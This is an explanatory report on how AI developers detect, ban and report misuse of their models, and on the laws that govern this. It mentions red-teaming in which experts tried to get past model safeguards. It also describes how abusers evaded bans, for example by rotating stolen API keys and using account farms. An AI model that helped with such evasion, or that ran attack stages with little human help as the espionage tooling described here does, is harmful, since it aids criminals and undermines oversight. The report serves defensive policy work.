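In early 2026 Anthropic was looking to hire a *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, who would test what Claude can do in these fields, work out how people might misuse it and find ways to prevent that. The job is mainly about rules and tests, so investigators would still have to handle individual cases.

Anthropic asked for a PhD in a relevant field, at least five to eight years of experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and knowledge of radiological weapons such as dirty bombs. It offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year. A PhD in the United States usually takes about five years, so a suitable candidate would have started training roughly a decade before applying.

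Anthropic was advertising the post by 13 January 2026, according to a job board. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) covered the search on 17 March, and Anthropic had a listing for the post dated 28 April. The first and last dates are 105 days apart, though the April listing may have been a repeat or a search for a second person. The company may already have had chemical weapons experts. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic said the post was in line with others it had created for sensitive subjects.

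AI developers compete with government and universities for these specialists. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, and that talent was going to companies instead of government. A developer that recruits a government scientist gains a reviewer, but the government may lose someone who could have assessed the developer's warnings. Universities may also lose the scientists who train the next generation of specialists.

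The evidence that the pool of specialists is small is mostly indirect. Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, but most of them may not work on biology. OpenAI provided better evidence when it found that most people skilled at defeating a model's safeguards could not judge whether a biological answer was harmful, while most biologists had no experience of defeating safeguards. It paired them up for its most sophisticated tests, which works but requires two people where one with both skills would have been enough.

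Secrecy makes the shortage harder to fix. Anthropic kept the details of its biological threat scenarios private to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, and OpenAI left information that might help attackers out of its public account. Both had good reasons, but newcomers can't learn this work from published examples as investigators of influence operations can. A developer has to decide to trust them before they can learn it from colleagues. Experts who gained their experience in government may also be unable to discuss parts of it with a new employer.

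The Jerusalem Post reported warnings that efforts to make AI models safer could expose the models to more weapons information during training and testing. A developer therefore has reason to limit how much of such information it collects and how many people handle it, which makes it harder to train a large team quickly.

### Could outside consultants do the work?

Developers already rely on consultants for much of their expertise in biological misuse. Anthropic consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio about how someone might use a model to make a weapon. SecureBio also tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, with a team that included two virologists who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses. Hiring consultants makes sense for a task with a fixed scope, such as designing a test before a model's release, because the developer gets rare skills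 without employing someone for years, and outsiders may notice assumptions that employees have stopped questioning.

Consultants are less suited to live investigations. The two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent, and seven other experts spent three to five hours each on a separate assessment. In the bird flu case, however, the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Whoever assessed that case needed access to private conversations, time to read them and knowledge of what Claude could do. A developer can give a consultant all of this, but it has to arrange the contract, permissions and secure systems beforehand.

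The developer must also make the final decision on what to permit, even when well-qualified outsiders do the testing. OpenAI asked 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to try to get past its safeguards. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI then reviewed those 16 submissions and either fixed the problem or decided that its rules allowed the answer.

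A small developer with few biological cases might still do better with consultants on call than with a full-time virologist. Its ordinary investigators could investigate the accounts and send scientific questions to the consultants. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two, so this is a judgement about costs and likely caseloads. Relying on consultants would work least well in an emergency that affected several companies at once. SecureBio, for example, has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could not work full-time for everyone.

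An employee would also have to recognise which cases to send to a consultant. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the filter had blocked every request, and no consultant would have heard about it unless someone at Anthropic had noticed the military institute and asked why it was there.

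## What does it take to ban a user and keep them out?

Anthropic found that within weeks of its bans in the mosquito-borne virus case, the operator of the covert platform was back, developing it through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. *Ban evasion*, or returning to a service after a ban, can be almost as quick as the ban itself, because a new account may require little more than an email address and a phone number.

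A developer that wants a ban to last must find the user's other accounts, recognise the user if they return, and stop business customers and resellers from giving that person access. It also needs an appeals process for people it bans by mistake.

### Linking accounts

Investigators look for connections between accounts, such as a shared payment card, device or internet address. They also look for similar behavior, such as users giving Claude identical instructions or working through the same custom program.

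Most of these connections can have innocent explanations. Families share cards, colleagues share office networks, and thousands of strangers can share one exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Anthropic found that two Chinese surveillance operations shared one such exit point, which gave investigators a lead but could not prove who was behind an account. Payment records don't help with free accounts, and one Iranian malware developer spread the work across free accounts registered under 16 separate organisations.

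A banned user may find it harder to change their habits than their payment card or address. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, using a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic expected the person to try again, so it built detectors around the operation's habits. It could build them only after someone had investigated the case. Such detectors also need to be tested against ordinary conversations, or they may flag small publishers who work in batches.

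In Anthropic's drone case, the content of most of the accounts would not have revealed the drone project. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small group, probably freelancers in Russia, that was writing software for a swarm of armed drones. The group designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. It had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The group opened the accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start the drone project until mid-May, so there was no weapons work to detect at registration.

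As in the biological cases, the group had also broken Anthropic's rules on supported countries. Without that breach, Anthropic would have had to decide whether to close eight accounts with clean records because of the ninth. The group could have continued its work from those eight if they stayed open, but closing them might have punished a colleague who knew nothing about the drones.

### Learning from past bans

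A developer can recognise a returning user only if it kept a record of the earlier ban. The reseller whose customer wrote the grant application on smallpox-related viruses had opened a new account with a randomly generated email address. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to intermediary servers that a banned "account farm" had also used. Without a record of the account farm, the reseller would have looked like a new customer.

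Even with a record, a developer can miss someone. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account besides the one OpenAI had banned. Another company's records may help a developer find some of the people it would otherwise miss. Anthropic found a political influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's own service.

Past bans can also help a team decide which cases to prioritise. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's year-long study of cyber misuse. They summarised each user's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

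They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would still stand out.

Two-thirds of the 832 users had developed malware with Claude. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

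Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques used predicted risk well. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it had used 30 techniques and several low-risk users had used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Analysts who review the most skilled-looking users first could therefore be late in reaching some of the most dangerous ones.

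Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably leaves out many people Anthropic stopped early. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The scores are hard for anyone else to reproduce because they draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the most capable attackers may prefer open models or other providers, in which case the study understates their activity.

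The study does not report how many of the 832 users came back, so we can't tell whether the bans worked. Learning from bans also takes time. A new team would start with no investigated bans, and Anthropic needed a year of them before it could compare the first half of the year with the second.

### Stolen keys and business customers

Many people reach Claude through another company's product. The developer may know the company but not its users, and cutting off the company would also cut off its legitimate users. In the mosquito-borne virus case, scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with "zero data retention" arrangements, under which Anthropic doesn't keep the conversations. Contracts that prohibit resale are of limited use unless the developer can tell when a customer breaks them.

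Stolen API keys create a different problem, because the account belongs to one of the victims. Extortionists affiliated with ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, used a stolen key for about three weeks. In that time, Anthropic reported, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. In another break-in, the group went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so they could do a lot of harm in three weeks.

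A French-speaking hacktivist relied on stolen keys for a month while attacking European political parties, media and think tanks. The attacker rotated between keys so that the malicious traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. Anthropic says that in the cases it examined, the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and did not break into its own.

Banning the account in such a case would punish the customer. The developer has to cancel the key, warn the owner and help them replace it without letting the thief take the new one. That may be difficult because some criminals have installed software on victims' devices that kept collecting new credentials. To notice the theft, the developer needs to know what the customer's normal activity looks like. A burst of hacking from an online shop's key would be obvious, but a security company's normal work may resemble an attack, and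 it could take months to learn to tell them apart.

### A copying campaign with thousands of accounts

Banning individual accounts is least effective against a group that can replace those accounts in bulk. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured came from operators it linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They collected Claude's written reasoning and used it to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, the operators sent nearly 3 million a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

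The operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Anthropic did not publish how long the interruption lasted.

Anthropic described similar campaigns by other Chinese companies:

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | More than 151 million | May to July 2026 |
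| Moonshot | 5,380 | More than 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Not published | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | 273 | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The account totals suggest that a simple limit on use would not be enough, though they do not always cover the same days as the exchanges. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged up to about 860 exchanges per account per day, which a developer could notice. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude. Spread evenly over its 5,380 accounts, that would be fewer than six requests per account per day, about as many as an ordinary user makes.

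For this reason, Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together. This is harder when several organisations use the same supplier. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation in the same week. That accusation gives Anthropic's claims some outside support, but it does not confirm the number of accounts or exchanges.

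### Identity checks

A developer can make new accounts harder to open by asking for proof of identity. In mid-April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which Free Press Journal described as a first for a major consumer chatbot. Persona, an outside company, carries out the checks.

According to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short blog post, Anthropic planned to use ID checks from 8 July on personal accounts that it suspected of abuse or of belonging to children. By September, Anthropic could demand a check if it saw signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic had not said what share of users would face a check.

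An identity check makes it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts, and it gives the developer something to compare with later registrations. It can't establish what a person intends to do, and it may not establish who is using the account, since people can lend, sell or lose control of a verified identity. One criminal group in Anthropic's report got past the identity checks of other online services partly by tricking victims into completing genuine checks on its behalf.

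The blog post also reported that the checks did not apply to business customers or people using the API, so they would not cover the customers whose keys the ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist stole. But extending the checks would require honest users to hand over sensitive documents, and a breach at the company that checks them could expose many people at once.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

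The number of accounts Anthropic bans has grown enormously. The table combines its updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
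| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic did not explain why. It may have made more mistakes as it banned accounts in bulk, or its reviewers may have become better at finding mistakes or more willing to admit them. The totals may also cover different violations, since the two updates from 2025 mention only breaches of the Usage Policy, while the two from 2026 also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

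None of these figures gives the rate of wrongful bans. Only about 3.5% of the bans in early 2026 led to an appeal. Somebody who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban, which lowers the appeal rate and makes the system look more accurate than it may be for real people. Some innocent users also give up without appealing, and others may open a new account, which could then look like ban evasion.

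Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 46 people on eight-hour shifts each day, including weekends. Anthropic has not published how long a review takes or how much of the work is automated, so the real number could be much lower or higher.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in to the closed account and fill in a form. It promises a reply as soon as possible but sets no deadline. Some banned users can still export their data, which limits what they lose while they wait. No AI Lockout, a campaign on behalf of people who have lost their accounts, argues that every appeal should get a real review, a stated reason and a way to regain access. It complains that ordinary users often submit a form and hear nothing, while a public post can sometimes persuade a company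 to look again.

OpenAI publishes less that outsiders can compare. Its *Trust & transparency* page has counts of government requests and child-safety reports but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals, although it links to separate reports under EU law.

If a developer gives detailed reasons for a ban, a banned scammer could use them to avoid detection next time. The developer can reduce that risk by naming the rule the user broke and the general kind of activity, without revealing which signal led to the detection.

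Security professionals are especially likely to be flagged by mistake because their work resembles an attack. When Mishcon de Reya tested Claude Fable, it found that the model's safeguards interrupted routine security work. The safeguards only blocked requests, but a developer that banned people after repeated blocks would lose some of its most responsible customers. As it does for biologists, Anthropic makes exceptions for approved defenders through a verification programme.

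The EU's Digital Services Act sets minimum standards for appeals. Article 17 generally requires a service that stores users' content to give a clear and specific reason when it suspends or closes an account over that content. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide them. Article 21 also lets users take the dispute to a certified independent body, though its decision does not bind the platform.

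These duties may not cover every banned chatbot user. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and its overview does not list those aspects. A user banned over a private conversation therefore can't tell from the overview whether they have these rights.

### How long the system takes to build

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published when it began building its enforcement system or how long each part took. The clearest dates are for Anthropic's identity checks. About twelve weeks passed between the first checks in mid-April 2026 and the wider use planned for 8 July, even though Anthropic was using another company's service. That excludes the time Anthropic spent choosing the company, agreeing a contract and connecting the service to its own systems.

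Anthropic banned more than a million accounts in the second half of 2024, at least 15 months before the checks began. It may have seen no need for the checks earlier, or it may have hesitated to ask users for their documents, so the gap does not measure how long the work took.

The parts of the system differ in how much they depend on past data. These are inferences from how each part works, since no developer has published a comparison:

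| Part | Usefulness at the start | What improves it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, device and network links | Can connect accounts that are active now | Records that reveal links to banned users |
| Behavioural detection | Low | Investigated cases and months of ordinary use |
| Detection of returning users | None | A record of past bans |
| Detection of stolen keys | Can catch obvious changes | Knowledge of each customer's normal activity |
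| Identity checks | Useful once connected | A record of banned identities |
| Appeals | Useful once staff are trained | Reversed bans that reveal faulty rules |

A developer in a hurry could buy identity checks, hire a contractor to review appeals, and ask other companies for indicators. But it could not buy or recreate records of its own customers' behaviour that it had never kept or had already deleted. How long it may keep such records depends partly on the law.

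Delay matters because a ban can't take back what a user has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the platform was running on the customer's own machines with a local AI model. The ban ended Claude's help with further development, but the platform could keep running.

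## What does the law allow or require a developer to do with evidence of misuse?

Suppose a filter at an American AI developer flags a conversation in which a user asks for help growing a dangerous bacterium. Before anyone can act on the flag, the developer has to know whether its staff may read the conversation, how long they may keep it and whom they may tell. The answers depend on the contract that covers the account, the country where the user lives and the type of harm.

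### Reading and keeping the conversation

Staff can usually read conversations from ordinary consumer accounts, because the terms of service and privacy policy typically allow this for enforcing the developer's rules. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main US law on stored messages, restricts companies from sharing messages with outsiders more than it restricts them from reading messages on their own systems. The developer still has to decide which employees may open which conversations, and to log each time they do.

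Business customers often negotiate stricter terms, such as zero data retention. Under such a contract, a filter can still block a request, but investigators cannot review it later because the developer has not kept it.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a partial solution called Private Safety Processing. The customer's data stays on systems the customer controls, or in storage encrypted with the customer's own keys. OpenAI's software can analyse the data for patterns of serious abuse, but OpenAI's employees can't see the data. The software keeps only narrowly defined signals about any abuse it finds. Such a signal might justify closing an account. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether a biologist was working on a vaccine or a weapon, and the police would probably want the conversation itself.

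No general US law sets how long a developer must keep chatbot conversations, so companies choose their own periods. Under the policy Anthropic published in 2025, it could keep flagged consumer conversations for up to two years, and the safety scores attached to them for up to seven.

Some investigations need old records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which federal investigators knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. In September 2025 the investigators obtained a warrant that identified the account by that prompt. The suspect had typed it around 18 April, so a company that deleted every conversation after 30 days could not have found it.

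Storing more conversations to catch returning offenders also increases the amount of user data that a developer may have to hand over in lawsuits unrelated to safety. On 5 January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to news organisations suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) noted.

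### Telling the authorities without a court order

If the Stored Communications Act covers the conversation about the bacterium, the developer may not disclose its content to anyone outside the company unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. Pell and Salgado (2024) argue in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that Congress meant the list of exceptions to be complete, since the list even includes delivering a message to its intended recipient.

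The most useful exception is for emergencies. As printed in the U.S. Code (2010), it lets a provider give communications to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. It does not require the provider to disclose anything. The provider must also judge what counts as an emergency, which is one reason OpenAI needs a written threshold for violent threats.

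If the user writes about releasing the bacterium at a railway station on Friday, the developer can tell the FBI at once. But the user may instead have spent two months at a military institute on research that could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Such a case resembles those Anthropic published in 2026 and is much harder to call an emergency.

Two other exceptions might help. A provider may disclose content when necessary to protect its own rights or property, which fits an attack on the developer better than a threat to the public. It may also give the police content that appears to concern a crime if it obtained the content "inadvertently", but a developer that runs filters to look for crime would have trouble arguing that it found the evidence by accident.

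The Act also restricts giving customer records, such as names and network addresses, to US government bodies, with a similar exception for emergencies. If a case is worrying but not an emergency, the developer may therefore have to describe the problem in general terms, preserve the evidence and wait for a warrant. It could also argue that users consented to disclosure when they accepted its terms, but a court might not treat a general clause as consent.

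The police can also approach the developer first. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. These figures do not show how often OpenAI volunteered information.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Congress wrote the Act for companies that provide services for sending and receiving electronic communications and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. A chatbot fits these categories awkwardly because the user exchanges messages with the company's own software.

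Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act does apply. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data sent between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though one end is a computer. They have also treated search queries as content. A prompt resembles a search query, and in her view the model's answer is content too.

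She finds some support in the Sherlock Holmes warrant, because the agent who applied for it cited the Act, though she admits he may have copied the wording from his usual template. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, specialists on a 2026 conference panel also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots, but accepted that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

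In July 2024, however, the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta, because they could access and use their customers' information. Adrian Pina, who was awaiting trial for the murder of his brother, had sought the brother's messages from the companies for his defence. They had replied that the Act prohibited them from handing the messages over.

AI developers also scan conversations for misuse, and some use those conversations to improve their products, so the same reasoning could put chatbots outside the Act. Pell and Salgado object that no other court had taken this view and that making a service safer is part of providing it. They point out that under the ruling, an email company could lose the Act's protection for its users' messages by scanning them for malware or child sexual abuse material. Snap and Meta asked the California Supreme Court to review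 the decision, and the digital rights group EFF urged the court to overrule it.

If the Act does not apply, a developer has more freedom to warn the authorities about a user, but users lose its protection against companies selling or giving away their conversations. Until that question is settled, following the Act is the cautious choice for a developer, though it may lead the developer to withhold a warning it was free to give.

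The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government searches, protects chatbot histories. The Supreme Court was then considering *Chatrie*, a case about location data held by Google. According to Best Lawyers, a legal directory, the Court has since refused to treat sharing such data with a company as a waiver of privacy. The Fourth Amendment matters most when the police demand data, and less when a developer reports a user on its own initiative, unless the developer is acting on the government's behalf.

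These questions are unsettled, but OpenAI already releases content to the police only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent", according to the policy Pfefferkorn quotes. She found the policy of xAI, the developer of Grok, less clear because it also mentions subpoenas, which are easier to obtain.

### When the user is in Europe

If the person asking about the bacterium lives in Germany, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. The developer needs a legal basis for reading the conversation, and preventing abuse can qualify as a "legitimate interest" if the user's rights do not outweigh it. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but the developer may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for that purpose. If it keeps a flagged conversation for two years, it must be able to explain why two months would not be enough.

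The GDPR allows a company to report a crime. Its preamble describes passing evidence of possible criminal acts or threats to public security to a competent authority as a legitimate interest. But Article 10 limits the processing of data about criminal offences, which can make it harder for companies to share a list of suspected offenders. Under Article 48, an order from a court or authority outside the EU does not by itself justify a data transfer unless an international agreement supports the order.

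Choosing which authority to notify is difficult. The Stored Communications Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so its emergency exception does not clearly let an American company send the conversation directly to the German police. The company might go through the FBI, or through the Irish subsidiary that serves its European customers. The US CLOUD Act allows agreements under which American companies can answer orders directly from certain other countries, but these do not help a developer that wants to warn an authority before receiving an order.

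European law may even require a developer to warn the authorities. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content and suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. If it can't identify that state, it must inform the authorities of its home state or Europol. This duty, like the right to appeal a ban, applies only to the parts of a chatbot service that fall under the Act, and it is uncertain which parts do.

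A developer can't work all this out in the hour after possible misuse is flagged, so it needs a list that gives, for each country, the responsible authority, the company that controls the data and the permitted route.

### Warning competitors

The developer may also want to tell rival companies about the account, since the user could go to them next. The Stored Communications Act is less of an obstacle here because it generally lets a provider give account records, such as email and network addresses, to a private company, though not the conversations themselves. European users' records still fall under the GDPR.

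Sharing evidence with competitors also raises antitrust concerns, because antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Sharing criminals' network addresses carries little risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The risk grows if rivals also discuss prices or product plans, or agree to refuse a customer. Sharing is safer if each company receives the evidence and decides for itself whether to ban the user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement among its members, but a contract can't exempt them from antitrust law.

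Congress can permit companies to share evidence of misuse, and did so for one type of information, indicators of cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share these indicators with the government or each other. It also overrides other laws that would prevent the sharing, provided that the companies first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

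CISA 2015's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. The law lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has renewed it through short-term funding bills, the latest of which runs to 11 December 2026.

The law has support from both parties, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, was blocking a long-term renewal. He wanted the renewal to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The House of Representatives put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses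 Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

In early December 2026, CISA 2015 was in force but close to expiry, and the two bills that could renew it, the funding bill and the defence bill, were both in doubt. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that there was no agreed plan for the funding bill as of 30 November. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that the defence bill might fail for the first time in decades and that negotiators were considering attaching it to the funding bill. Paul will lose his committee chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January. This may remove the main obstacle to a long renewal, but it would not prevent a lapse before then.

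Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. If so, it is more likely to deter AI developers that are still setting up sharing arrangements than companies that have exchanged indicators for years.

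The law's scope is also a problem. Daniel thought its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he wanted Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks. Biological misuse is further from the law's purpose. A stolen API key used for hacking could produce cyber threat indicators, but a scientist's attempts to redesign a toxin probably would not. Ordinary antitrust and privacy law would then apply to a developer that warned competitors about the scientist.

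### When the developer has to report

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, and the EU has its own rules. Most of these requirements would not apply to the conversation about the bacterium.

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

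The definition is much narrower than the name suggests. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the law reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model if any of these leads to death or injury, as well as certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A user caught planning an attack does not fit any of these categories. The 24-hour rule does not cover that case either, because it applies only to incidents that already meet the definition.

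In August 2026 OpenAI called for updates to SB 53 that would, among other things, require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Those proposals address what a model might do before its release and would not require reports about customers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. By the time the governor signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so it too appears to leave out most user misuse.

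The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The accompanying voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

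The European definition can include misuse, because it covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. If someone used a model to plan an attack that killed people, the developer might have to report it. But the harm generally has to occur first, so a developer that stops a user in time may have nothing to report under these rules.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a broader duty in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. One claim in it might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software weaknesses.

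Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega based each part of the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also require reports of some near misses.

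Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes a reporting requirement and gives the example of a developer that discovers someone using its model to help create a biological weapon. The developer would have to report this even if nobody had died, so the proposal fits user misuse much better than the existing laws do.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover user misuse? |
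|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, or certain weight thefts, losses of control and deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Only after catastrophic harm |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Apparently as in California |
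| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only if serious harm has followed |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspected crime that threatens life or safety | Promptly | Police or judicial authorities | Yes, where the Act covers the service |
| Apollo Research's proposal | An event that weakens a claim in the national security case | 24 hours | A government agency | Yes, for threats to national security |

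A weakness of the proposal's trigger is that developers would write the claims themselves, so a company with vaguer claims might have fewer incidents to report. In Anthropic's mosquito-borne virus case, the filter blocked every related request, which arguably supported a claim that the safeguards worked, but the case would have weakened a claim that people in unsupported countries could not reach the model.

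The deadline also starts to run only when the developer discovers something to report, so a developer with few investigators could comply fully while discovering very little. Once it did discover something, it would need people who could assess the case and write to the agency within a day, even at weekends. A strict deadline therefore increases the need for standing capacity but does not create that capacity.

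### Child-abuse reports as a contrast

US law gives developers clearer instructions on child sexual abuse than on any other form of misuse. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The Stored Communications Act contains a specific exception for these reports. Since 2024 the law has also required providers to preserve the reported material for a year, though it does not require them to search for such material.

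NCMEC opened its CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, in 1998. When OpenAI released ChatGPT 24 years later, it did not have to negotiate a recipient, a form or a legal exception for its reports.

| Period | OpenAI's reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

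The number of reports rose about 79-fold from 2024 to 2025 and by another 69% from 2025 to 2026, to roughly 700 a day. The 2024 figures come from WIRED, which published them in December 2025. OpenAI published the 2025 figures in its report on child safety and the 2026 figures on its transparency page.

These numbers do not count the people who misused ChatGPT, because OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content and files supplementary reports in especially serious cases. The numbers also do not count the children police identified or the offenders they arrested. A company will file more reports if it gains users, lets people upload more images or improves its detection, even if the proportion of abusive users stays the same.

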